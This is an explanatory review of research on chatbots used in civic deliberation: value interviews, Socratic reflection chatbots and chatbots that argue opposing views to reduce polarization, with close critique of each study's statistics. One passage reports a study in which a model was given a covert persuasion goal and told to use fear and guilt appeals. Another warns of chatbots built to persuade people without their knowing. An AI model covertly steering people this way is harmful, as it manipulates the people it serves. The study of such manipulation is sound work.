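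Average support fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for an increase, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the pro-increase chatbot differed significantly from the neutral one, although the abstract suggests that both did. Without the neutral group, the researchers might have attributed the whole 0.44-point fall to the pro-cuts chatbot's arguments, even though support fell by more than half as much with the neutral chatbot.

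The next table gives the percentage of each political group who raised or lowered their rating. The groups ranged from 18 to 68 people.

| | Pro-cuts chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Pro-increase chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 34% up, 23% down | 26% up, 17% down | 48% up, 12% down |
| Moderates | 17% up, 44% down | 32% up, 11% down | 40% up, 30% down |
| Liberals | 11% up, 35% down | 13% up, 13% down | 37% up, 11% down |

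The ratings offer little support for Wise and colleagues' conclusion that people whose values clashed with the chatbot's message often became more entrenched. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after talking to the pro-cuts chatbot, but so did 9 of 35 with the neutral one. The researchers also report that the pro-increase chatbot backfired with 32 of 62 liberals, but those 32 left their rating unchanged. Only seven liberals lowered it, a slightly smaller share than with the neutral chatbot. Many liberals had started near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to go lower.

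The written explanations contain better signs of entrenchment. One conservative began by saying that safety was very important and, after hearing the case for cuts, called defence "a very huge necessity for citizens". The results can reasonably be read as resistance among people with firm views, but not as a general backfire effect. The study also can't support the researchers' claim that framing alone changes minds, because both persuasive chatbots were instructed to convince people. Of the 514 recruits, 178 are missing from the results, mostly because they dropped out or had technical problems.

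A town worried about chatbots with hidden goals might try to ban manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's effectiveness depends on such tactics. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In some conversations they also told it to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in others they told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead. The nine studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

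On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but neither changed significantly more than the other. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. Banning manipulative language is still worthwhile, since people deserve honest treatment whether or not the manipulation works. But a town that wants to prevent hidden influence also has to make sure the chatbot has no goal beyond the interview. Publishing the system prompt would let others check for such a goal.

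Wise and colleagues suggest labelling replies with the value they appeal to, such as "security" or "equity", and listing these values at the end of the session, but they did not test this. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, which is a reason to doubt that labels alone would protect people, though labels would make it easier for others to check the chatbot.

### Distortion or learning?

Some changes are welcome. The carer may never have asked herself whether she cares about privacy in general or only about her patients' trust, and she may decide only when asked. If people partly form their values by talking about them, the interview helps her work out what she thinks, and a record made afterwards might be more faithful to her than one made before.

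The opposing view is that elicitation is a form of measurement and should leave people's values unchanged. The council asked what residents care about so that it could act on the answers, and it should not change those values first. The objection is stronger when one chatbot interviews everybody, because it may push them all the same way. People may also mistake the chatbot's arguments for their own conclusions, which Wise and colleagues call misattribution of reasoning.

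Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons that they are free to reject, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason. The carer might change her mind because she learns that the council will delete the records within an hour, which is a relevant fact. But she might also change it because the chatbot asked six questions about her convenience and one about her patients, which gives her no new reason to examine.

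The shift toward personal values in the 200-person experiment is harder to classify. It resembles distortion because strangers with different priorities moved in the same direction on average. But people who advise others may tend to overlook their own advice to look after themselves, and a conversation could correct that. The shift faded, but this doesn't settle whether it was distortion or learning, because the next dilemma was different and may have called for different values. A lasting change isn't necessarily learning either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, five-minute chats with a chatbot built to shift moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later. A better test would be to tell people what the chatbot had emphasised, let them hear the opposite emphasis, and see whether they still held the new view.

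A town can avoid part of this dispute by deciding what it wants to know. It could ask residents about their values before the interview, right after it and again a week later. The first answers would show what people valued beforehand, and the last what they thought once the conversation's effect had worn off. *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring values before the conversation, separately from it or after a delay, for much the same reason. The town would also need a comparison group that answered the same questions without an interview.

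People whose views are measured beforehand may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Frantzi and colleagues tried to limit this by asking a single question about feminism and placing it among questions on other subjects. The town could use before-and-after measurements to detect whether the interviews had changed people, but not to learn which of those changes the residents would endorse.

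### Value profiles in the wrong hands

A good interview reveals what would change someone's mind. A company that sells number-plate cameras could use the transcripts to tell the carer that the system protects patients and the night worker that it treats every driver equally. An employer could learn which staff distrust authority. The month of chats with Day showed that even small talk can give a model a rough idea of someone's values, and an interview about values collects much more information.

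It is unclear how much such profiles would help a persuader. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and a larger one that found only small effects. Frantzi and colleagues cite work in which a chatbot that shared the user's values was more persuasive and one that didn't sometimes backfired. Even a small advantage could matter in a close vote. Carrella and colleagues (2025), cited by Wise and colleagues, found that telling people they were being microtargeted did not eliminate the advantage of microtargeted messages. Exposure can also harm someone without persuading them.

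Deleting the records is the most direct safeguard against misuse, but the town would have to delete the audio, the transcripts, any backups and whatever the chatbot's provider has kept. Removing names is not enough, because neighbours could still recognise the carer from a card about someone who visits six or seven patients a day on particular streets, and through her identify the patients she was trying to protect.

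Deleting the transcripts also makes the other safeguards harder to apply, because nobody can then check whether a card accurately reflects what the resident said or whether the chatbot led the conversation. The town could keep the transcripts for a fixed period, let residents compare them with their cards, and have independent reviewers read a sample from people who agree to it. It could then remove identifying details from the approved cards and delete everything else. But if the provider keeps its own copies, the town cannot honestly promise that the transcripts will be deleted, so it should settle this in the contract before the first interview.

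## Chatbots that question people before they deliberate

The town wanted to use its interviews to learn what residents value without changing their values. A reflection chatbot also asks questions, but it is meant to affect how people think. Its developers instruct it to help people examine their own views without supplying arguments or conclusions. They hope this reflection will help people have better discussions later with those who disagree with them.

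Suppose a resident says the cameras will keep children safe. An interviewer would ask why that matters to her and write down the answer. A reflection chatbot might ask exactly how the cameras would reduce accidents, which steps in her explanation she is sure about, and what a neighbour who opposes the cameras would say. She would then go to the public meeting knowing which parts of her case she can explain.

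### Can people deliberate alone?

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of private thinking "deliberation within". As Minozzi (2023) explains, public deliberation also requires people to weigh reasons, which each person does privately. Goodin therefore argues that individual deliberation should supplement the public kind. There is also a practical argument for this, since public sessions are long and have to be scheduled for a time when everyone can come.

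Some of the effect of citizens' juries may come from jurors' private reflection. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 study by Goodin and Niemeyer in which jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussions.

Helping people think by asking them questions goes back to Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped others bring out their own ideas. Socrates could also be a fierce cross-examiner, and reflection chatbots are closer to a gentler tradition named after the philosopher Leonard Nelson, in which a facilitator uses examples from people's own experience to help them find the limits of their understanding.

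People often understand things less well than they think, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A resident may feel she understands how cameras reduce traffic until someone asks her who checks the images, how soon the fine arrives, and why drivers would change their route instead of paying. According to Li and colleagues, Fernbach and others found in 2013 that asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work made them less confident that they understood it and less extreme in their views. Asking them to list reasons for their position had less effect.

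The opposing argument comes from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Someone thinking alone has no one to point out weak reasons, as a group would, and mostly collects support for what they already believe, so private reflection could make them more extreme. The evidence is mixed. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an influential 2006 study in which people who read balanced arguments ended up with stronger attitudes, but also newer studies that cast doubt on how common this is.

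A chatbot might combine the privacy of thinking alone with some of the challenge of a conversation. Revel and Pénigaud (2026) propose an "AI reflector" that questions people about their views and then generates a synthesis. Li and colleagues tested only the questioning. Revel is a senior author of their study, so it is not an independent test of the framework.

### The Google DeepMind and MIT experiment

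Li and colleagues asked 1,173 Americans, in groups of three, to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting local police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring some people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, study or do community service.

Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a reflection chatbot, some wrote down their thoughts alone, and some watched an unrelated video. After a second survey, each participant joined two others who had done the same activity. Each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without AI, and then took a final survey.

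The chatbot users and the writers saw the same questions about their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew, didn't know or were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue.

The chatbot's prompt is a useful guide for building similar chatbots. The model had to reply in two or three sentences, ask for the reason behind a view only once, and ask another question only if the answer would deepen the person's thinking. It could ask how the policy would work in practice, including the intermediate steps. It was not allowed to praise or criticise a view, or to try to make anyone less extreme. When someone asked for a fact, it had to suggest that they look it up. In the last two minutes, it helped the person sum up.

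Some of these rules address problems that developers had met earlier. Ji, Wang and Wang tried GPT-4 and Claude 2 as Socratic partners in *Building an AI Reflection Agent for Policy Deliberation* (2023). GPT-4 sometimes asked several questions at once, and it gave in to a user who insisted on a false claim. Claude 2 tended to answer questions instead of asking them. The team planned experiments on reflection and persuasion, but the paper contains no results from them.

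In one conversation from the 2026 experiment, a participant mildly supported the Medicaid requirement because people who get help from the government should contribute to society. The chatbot asked what someone would have to do to keep their coverage. The participant did not know, and said the position was sound only in the abstract. After the participant remarked that health produces wealth, the chatbot asked how this fitted with making people work for healthcare, and the participant noticed that the reasoning seemed "somewhat circular". In the group discussion, this person said that the requirement might be unfair to people too ill to work, and their support fell from 5 to 4.

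But the chatbot's prompt also allowed it to bring up one competing consideration besides asking questions. It told one opponent of facial recognition that supporters might see the quick identification of suspects as a necessary trade-off for public safety. People who wrote alone had to think of opposing arguments themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the difference came from the chatbot's questions or from hearing an opposing argument.

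### How the Discourse Quality Index works

Li and colleagues compared the discussions using the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists published in 2003. The index builds on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue with one another. Li's team adapted it slightly for online chat and scored every message about the policy on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What earns the top score |
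|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | Responding to what someone else has said |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | At least two complete explanations linking a demand to a reason |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | Appealing to the common good or to the needs of the worst off |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Saying something positive about people the policy affects |
| Respect for demands | 0–2 | Saying something positive about another person's proposal |
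| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging an opposing argument and valuing it |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Looking for common ground or a compromise on the policy itself |

A group's score is the average total score of its messages. In the town, "I'm against the cameras" would earn nothing for justification. The home worker would score much better with "You're right that cameras would slow the traffic, but a record of every trip could leak, so could the council delete it within an hour?" He would be responding to someone, giving a reason, valuing an opposing argument and proposing a compromise.

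The index doesn't measure whether any of this is true. It also favours people who look for agreement. A resident who carefully explains why no log of number plates is acceptable would score 0 for constructive politics, even if she helped everyone see what they disagree about.

### Better discussions, by a small margin

Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video and 0.19 points higher than groups that had written alone. These differences are 0.31 and 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Groups that had written alone scored almost the same as groups that had watched the video. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect.

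A gain this small would be hard to notice in any single discussion. Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two participants who strongly opposed facial recognition. The one who had written alone scored 3.80 in the discussion and the one who had talked to the chatbot scored 7.40, a gap nearly 20 times the average difference between the two conditions.

The chatbot's advantage over the video is also better supported than its advantage over writing. When the researchers weighted each group member equally, rather than each message, the difference between chatbot and writing was 0.18 points and just missed statistical significance. It is unclear which aspect of the discussions improved. Only one of the 21 comparisons on separate dimensions was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. In that comparison, chatbot users justified their views better than writers did.

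The gains appeared in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the chatbot's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations (0.27 points) over the video and 0.30 standard deviations over writing. In the 88 groups without opposing views, it was close to zero. This makes sense, because preparing for an opposing argument is of little use if nobody makes one. But with so few of these groups, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval compared with the video runs from −0.27 to 0.32 points, which includes the 0.27-point gain in the groups that disagreed. The chatbot may well help more when people disagree, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

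Before the discussion, chatbot users also rated their understanding of the other side's reasons higher than the writers did (d = 0.17) and higher than the video watchers did (d = 0.16). They reported more empathy with opponents than the writers did, but not significantly more than the video watchers did. These are self-ratings, and nobody checked whether people could state an opponent's argument accurately. The questions also concerned people with the opposite view on one policy, not supporters of the other party, so the experiment did not measure affective polarization.

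### Did writing alone make people more extreme?

After writing alone, people were 0.13 points further from the middle of the scale than people who had watched the video, where the greatest possible distance is 3 (d = 0.14). Li and colleagues see this as support for Mercier and Sperber's view of solitary reasoning, but the support is weak. The result only just reached significance, and the researchers did not correct for making 18 survey comparisons at that stage. Writers were also not significantly more extreme than chatbot users, and after the group discussion people in all three conditions were almost equally extreme.

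Writers also rated their understanding of the policy lower than the other participants rated theirs. According to the theory of explanatory depth, this should have made them more moderate, but the opposite happened, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why. The writing task may not have been a fair test of the theory, since people had to write what they knew, not explain step by step how the policy would work. About 42% of the writers admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of the chatbot users, probably because the chatbot didn't press everyone on this point. People who admitted a gap felt less informed, but their contributions to the discussion were no better.

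### Opinions changed earlier, but not more

The next table shows how much people's ratings moved on the 7-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the seven minutes | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| People who changed their rating in that time | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| People who switched between support, neutral and opposition in that time | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
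| Average change from the first survey to the last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the group's range during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People who talked to the chatbot changed their minds more before the discussion than people who watched the video, but by the end both groups had changed by about the same amount. During the discussion, the video group moved by 0.70 points on average and the chatbot group by 0.55. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway.

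Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people, and the overall direction of change was similar in all three conditions. But talking with two other people for ten minutes could have undone the chatbot's influence. A town that used a reflection chatbot without holding a meeting afterwards would not have that correction. Some of the early change may also have come from new facts, because the chatbot told people who asked for information to look it up themselves. Chatbot users who did so moved by 0.76 points during the reflection stage, though there were only a few of them.

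The last row of the table is only weak evidence that the chatbot helped groups agree. Li and colleagues found that the range narrowed in all three conditions, but they report no test of whether it narrowed more in one condition than in another. The published figures allow a rough check. The result for the video groups (p = .008) implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the chatbot groups' result is about as uncertain, the 0.19-point difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance.

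The measurement also starts after the seven minutes of reflection, so it misses any effect the chatbot had already had on the range. So there is no good evidence that questioning people beforehand left these groups closer together.

The group's make-up seems to have mattered more. In one-sided groups, people moved 0.32 points further from the middle during the discussion, whether or not they had reflected first. In groups with opposing views, they barely became more extreme. The researchers did not assign people to one-sided groups at random, but they found a similar difference after allowing for the topic and people's starting positions.

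### The same model asked the questions and scored the answers

Gemma 4, an open Google model, powered the reflection chatbot and scored the discussions. It scored only messages that people had written, and the scoring prompt did not include what they had done beforehand. But people may have picked up some of the chatbot's way of arguing, and the model may give higher scores to arguments that resemble its own.

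To check the scores, Li and colleagues had Gemma score every message three times. The results were nearly identical, though a biased model can also give consistent scores. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all the messages. The two models' group scores had a correlation of 0.88, but both models come from Google and may share biases.

For the third check, three human raters scored each of 108 messages, and their combined totals had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's. On about half of the messages, the two totals differed by more than one point, which is several times the chatbot's average effect. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of messages, but the error would remain if Gemma systematically gave higher scores to the chatbot users' style.

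The paper reports how well Gemini's scores agree with Gemma's, but not whether the chatbot's advantage remains when Gemini's scores are used instead. Gemini had already scored every message, so checking this would have been easy and much more informative than measuring agreement.

### Socratic dialogue on deliberation.io

*Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two other experiments, with 5,000 participants in total, that tested whether questions make extreme views more moderate. Both took place on deliberation.io, an open-source platform for public discussion whose tools include a Socratic chatbot. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Enríquez is a researcher, helped develop the platform. According to the lab, in July 2025 Washington, D.C. became the first American city to adopt it.

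The first experiment in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. The registered plan describes five conditions. Some participants talked to a Socratic chatbot, which asked open questions about their argument and gave no opinions. Others wrote a paragraph supporting their view, talked to a chatbot about their feelings on the issue, had a chatbot correct their grammar, or waited for two minutes. Participants placed themselves on a scale from −5 to +5. The second experiment covered three more issues and compared only the Socratic chatbot with grammar correction.

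| Issue | Comparison | Effect of Socratic dialogue on extreme positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gun purchases by people with mental illnesses | Writing, talking about feelings, grammar correction | More moderate |
| Abortion | Grammar correction | More moderate, with the largest effect of the second experiment |
| Handgun regulation | Grammar correction | Smaller than for abortion |
| Voter ID requirements | Grammar correction | Smaller than for abortion |
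| Issues that participants had not discussed with the chatbot | Grammar correction | Little change |

Extreme answers can become milder on a second survey even without the intervention, and the comparison groups control for this. The grammar-correction group also used a chatbot, so using AI alone can't explain the effect.

*Beyond argumentation* reports moderation for the second experiment as a whole and gives no separate figures for handguns and voter ID in its summary, so the effect on either could be very small. Abortion was also the issue on which the parties already agreed most, so the chatbot may work best where there is least disagreement to reduce. Its effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their position, easily influenced by political leaders, and rarely in contact with the other party. The effects had only partly lasted a month later.

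People also became more willing to donate across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. These changes in behaviour suggest that the effect was not limited to their slider ratings, though neither measure directly tests how they felt about the other party.

Enríquez found that people became more moderate after the chatbot prompted them to argue for their own position, which Mercier and Sperber would expect to make them more extreme. DeepMind instructed its chatbot not to keep asking for such reasons. An analysis of Enríquez's conversations linked the moderation to considering other perspectives more, not to making better arguments. If that is right, encouraging moderation and improving arguments may require different kinds of questions. This could also explain why Li and colleagues found better discussions but did not find that chatbot users were less extreme than people who had watched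 a video.

Participants felt as much in control with the Socratic chatbot as in the other conditions, but it may still have influenced them in ways other than making them think. Questions can also persuade. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots designed to change people's political views, and PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that one of them asked reflective questions to try to do this. Interactive chatbots of this kind persuaded people little better than a single generic message did. Still, someone answering a chatbot's questions might not be able to tell whether it was designed to persuade them.

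### CONSIDER

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Oxford researchers Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether a chatbot should make people more moderate. They point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. On issues like abortion, they argue, both sides can have coherent values, and there may be no principled middle. They follow John Stuart Mill, who held that arguing with an opponent helps people understand their own position even if the opponent is wrong.

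Their prototype, CONSIDER, first questions the user like a reflection chatbot, then argues the other side. The user picks a topic such as immigration or war and narrows it to a concrete question. A chatbot asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A separate AI model uses this summary to create an opponent with its own core values, claims and commitments it won't give up. The opponent's position is fixed before the debate starts so that it doesn't drift toward whatever the user says.

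A third chatbot then argues from that position. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values should come first. At the end, the user sees where the two sides agreed and disagreed, which moral concerns came up, and an assessment of how willing the user was to admit uncertainty.

There is no evidence yet that CONSIDER works. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026, but to identify risks, not to measure benefits. They worried, for example, that users would try to win the argument, become more entrenched, or start to prefer arguing with a machine to talking with people. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for experiments on whether users understand their own and opposing views better afterwards, and whether they become more willing to discuss such issues with other people. If CONSIDER does work, its design will make it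 hard to tell whether the questions or the opposing arguments are responsible.

### Should the town question residents before a meeting?

A reflection chatbot would probably help residents who disagree about the cameras have a slightly better discussion, but it probably wouldn't bring their positions closer together. Socratic questions might make residents with extreme views somewhat more moderate, though the deliberation.io results suggest that this effect would vary by issue and could fade. None of these experiments tested whether answering a chatbot's questions made people more willing to accept a decision they opposed.

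In practice, many residents would also skip the chatbot. Li and colleagues grouped people who had all prepared the same way, so they couldn't test whether one well-prepared person improves the discussion for the others. If only the residents who already like debating use the chatbot, they may come to the meeting with better arguments, and the carer and the night worker, who have less time to prepare, may find it harder to be heard.

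## Chatbots that argue with people

Some researchers have built chatbots that make opposing arguments, which a reflection chatbot mostly leaves to the other people at the meeting. The chatbot learns where a person stands on an issue, then argues for the other side or for a position in the middle. If it persuades people on both sides, their views should end up closer together.

### What the chatbot is told to do

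Suppose the town asks how many of its residential streets should have cameras, from 1 (none) to 7 (all). The home worker answers 1, and a parent who worries about traffic answers 7. The council could tell a chatbot to move everyone to 4 and give it a list of arguments for cameras and a list against them. The chatbot would use the arguments for cameras with the home worker and the arguments against them with the parent. It would have the same goal, lists and tone for every resident, and would adapt only its choice of list and its replies to objections.

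Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, built a chatbot like this to discuss American support for Ukraine. Walter prompted GPT-4o to use simple language, correct factual errors, make people like it and say openly that it favored the middle position. If someone at either end of the scale refused to move to the middle, the chatbot was to try to move them one step toward it. Beforehand, the chatbot received only each person's answer on the scale.

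Other designs fix less in advance. In some, the model generates its own counterarguments to whatever the person has written, and in some it speaks as a supporter of a political party.

### Two trials that aimed for the midpoint

In December 2024, Walter asked 811 Americans what the next administration should do about Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter screened out everyone who chose the midpoint, 4 (keep support at its current level), so the results apply only to people who already leaned one way. The others talked for up to six minutes with either the arguing chatbot or a comparison chatbot.

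The paper calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but it was prompted to leave people with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". This may have kept some people from drifting toward the midpoint on the second survey, which would make the arguing chatbot look more effective than it was. The comparison chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed many people away from the midpoint, though. In its group, 9.1% moved toward the midpoint and 6.7% moved away. With the arguing chatbot, 32.8% moved toward it and 4.6% moved away. Most people in both groups didn't change their answer.

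In the second trial, in August 2025, Walter asked 838 Americans whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. About 280 people talked to a chatbot that argued for the midpoint. A similar number talked to a person from the opposite side, who would earn a dollar for moving them toward the midpoint. The rest read a list of ten arguments, five for immigration and five against, which the chatbot and the human persuaders had also received.

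Everyone in this trial received some form of persuasion, so the trial can compare the three methods but can't show how far people would have moved without any of them. Some drift toward the middle was likely anyway, especially since Walter had again excluded people at the midpoint, and someone who starts at 7 can only move down.

### What the percentages measure

Walter reports that the chatbot reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points in the first trial, and that all three methods reduced it by about 10 points in the second. The 20-point reduction doesn't mean that a fifth of the participants became moderates.

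The main measure is the distance between a person's answer and the midpoint, 4, which is at most three points. In the Ukraine trial, the arguing chatbot reduced the average distance by 0.39 points more than the comparison chatbot did. The human persuaders in the second trial began an average of 1.87 points from the midpoint. If people in the first trial began about as far out, 0.39 points is about 21% of their starting distance. The headline figure therefore appears to be a percentage of that distance, and "percentage points" is the wrong term for it.

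The same calculation roughly reproduces the figure of 10 for the immigration trial.

| Method | Change in average distance from 4 | Share of a starting distance of 1.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.14 | 8% |
| Human persuader | −0.10 | 5% |
| List of arguments | −0.24 | 13% |

The change with human persuaders was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the methods, but the printed list did at least as well as the chatbot.

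In the Ukraine trial, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell by less than the average distance did. Before talking to the arguing chatbot, liberals averaged 4.70 and conservatives 2.84. Afterwards they averaged 4.53 and 2.95, so the gap shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58. With the comparison chatbot, the gap went from 1.80 to 1.84.

Feelings changed even less. In the first trial, people felt no warmer toward those with very different opinions and were no more likely to think such opponents shared their moral values. People who had talked to the arguing chatbot said they understood these opponents better than other participants did, but they had already rated their understanding 2.5 points higher (out of 100) before the chat, and the test compared only the ratings afterwards. In the second trial, understanding fell in all three groups, though the fall in the chatbot group may be due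 to chance. The chatbot raised belief in shared moral values by 2.9 points. Participants could share a dollar with someone from the other side, and they gave 20 to 25 cents on average whichever method they had experienced.

Before anyone had argued, people who knew they were about to talk to a human rated their opponents nine points warmer than the other two groups did. This was one of the larger differences in feelings. Walter thinks expecting the conversation changed how they felt. Another possibility is that people who disliked their opponents turned down the invitation.

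### Listening changes feelings more than positions

Walter's chatbots all had a similar manner, so the trials can't show whether manner matters. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel varied the chatbot's manner in two experiments in early 2025, with 508 and 527 Americans. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy on 11-point scales. Each then talked with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot that argued against their view on the issue where they were most extreme.

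One version of the chatbot was firm and direct. Another hedged its claims and acknowledged the person's points, which psychologists call conversational receptiveness. A third did the same and also asked questions to show it was listening. The second experiment left out the receptive version that asked no questions. A comparison group chatted pleasantly about firefighters.

Across the two experiments, people who argued with the firm chatbot became less extreme than those who talked about firefighters by about 0.28 standard deviations, and people who argued with the listening chatbot did so by about 0.27. Both differences are about 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale of extremity. The first experiment alone showed no significant difference, so the result depends on combining the two.

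Without the firefighter group for comparison, the chatbot would have looked more than twice as effective. Across all participants, extremity fell by an average of 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. If arguing accounted for only about 0.3 points, people who had just talked about firefighters must have become less extreme by roughly 0.4. Some softening is normal on a second survey, and selecting each person's most extreme answer makes it more likely.

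The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to people's positions, but it clearly affected their feelings toward those who disagreed with them. On a cold-to-warm scale, people who talked to the listening chatbot warmed toward their opponents by 0.23 standard deviations more than the firefighter group, and by 0.55 more than people who talked to the firm chatbot. The firm chatbot therefore seems to have made people colder toward their opponents while making their opinions milder.

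People who had talked with the listening chatbot were also more willing to talk with a person who disagreed with them. In the second experiment, though, they were no more receptive than others when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the conversation, so they can't say how long the warmer feelings lasted.

### When the chatbot belongs to a party

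In real conversations, a supporter of the other party usually disagrees with you too, so it's hard to tell whether their party or their disagreement affects you. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose an issue and wrote their position, which GPT-4.1 summarised for them to check. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, because most political conversations are like this.

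The largest effects came from a chatbot that supported the other party but agreed with the participant. Affective polarization, measured as the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other, was 5.3 points lower than in the comparison group on a 100-point scale. The perceived distance between the parties on the issue was 9.6 points smaller. A chatbot that supported the participant's own party but disagreed with the participant produced reductions of 3.1 and 4.6 points. Participants' own positions did not become significantly more or less extreme in any group.

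Affective polarization can fall because people like their own party less, rather than because they like their opponents more. An opponent who agreed with them made people 4.3 points warmer toward the other party, but an ally who disagreed mainly made them 2.3 points cooler toward their own. In the town, a party supporter who hears a fellow supporter attack the cameras might become less fond of the party. That would lower measured polarization in the same way as goodwill toward the other side, so the measure can't be used to tell the two apart.

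A chatbot from the other party also seemed to reduce affective polarization when it disagreed with people, by 3.0 points. This effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. For Republicans, only the chatbot from the other party that agreed with them had a significant effect.

People in the comparison group talked with a chatbot that shared their party and their opinion, which may have strengthened their loyalty. If so, part of the difference between the groups comes from the comparison group becoming more polarized, and the other conversations reduced polarization by less than the figures suggest.

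Even the disagreeing chatbots in Kim and colleagues' study didn't change people's positions, although Walter's and Hruschka and Appel's chatbots did. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues measured how strongly people agreed with a summary of their own statement. People had checked and approved that summary a few minutes earlier, so few were likely to reject it. The conversations were also short, and Kim and colleagues designed the study to vary who the chatbot claimed to be and which side it took, rather than to find the most persuasive arguments.

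A chatbot can also represent the other party without being instructed to agree or disagree with the user. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,960 American partisans. Brief conversations corrected some of their misperceptions of the other party, made them feel warmer toward it, and made them more likely to take steps toward a real conversation across party lines. One experiment compared the chatbot with a game and with an equally polite AI conversation about a nonpolitical topic, which helps separate the effect of the political content from that of a friendly chat.

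These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier experiments, in which correcting people's beliefs about the other party had no consistent effect on animosity. Talking with a reasonable opponent may reduce animosity more reliably than seeing a corrected statistic. But a language model is playing the opponent, and Lira Luttges and colleagues acknowledge that a model may caricature the other party's views.

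### Which side should the person argue?

School debates often require students to defend a position they reject, on the theory that people persuade themselves better than others can. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works with a chatbot. Of the 527 American participants, 469 argued with GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting or oil drilling. In half of the chatbot conditions, people defended their own view while the chatbot took the other side. In the other half, they argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The other 58 participants wrote an essay for one side or the other.

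At first, people who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who played devil's advocate. The gap between their ratings of allies and opponents also shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that devil's advocates had little reason to reconsider when an eloquent chatbot kept defending their real opinion. About 17% of the devil's advocates didn't argue against their own opinion.

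The chatbot's tone mattered only for the devil's advocates, who felt less hostile to opponents after a cooperative discussion than after a debate. A £1 bonus for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it a blind spot did not reduce hostility further.

The comparison with essays is much less certain because few people wrote one. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot shifted their position 0.43 standard deviations further than those who wrote an essay. The difference in hostility narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot also lowered people's support for democratic norms relative to the essay, although 44% of participants had started with the highest possible score and could not go higher.

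Two weeks later, the devil's advocates described themselves as better at seeing other people's perspectives than they had after the first session. Their own arguments may have had a delayed effect. But the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, and the corresponding comparison included only ten essay writers.

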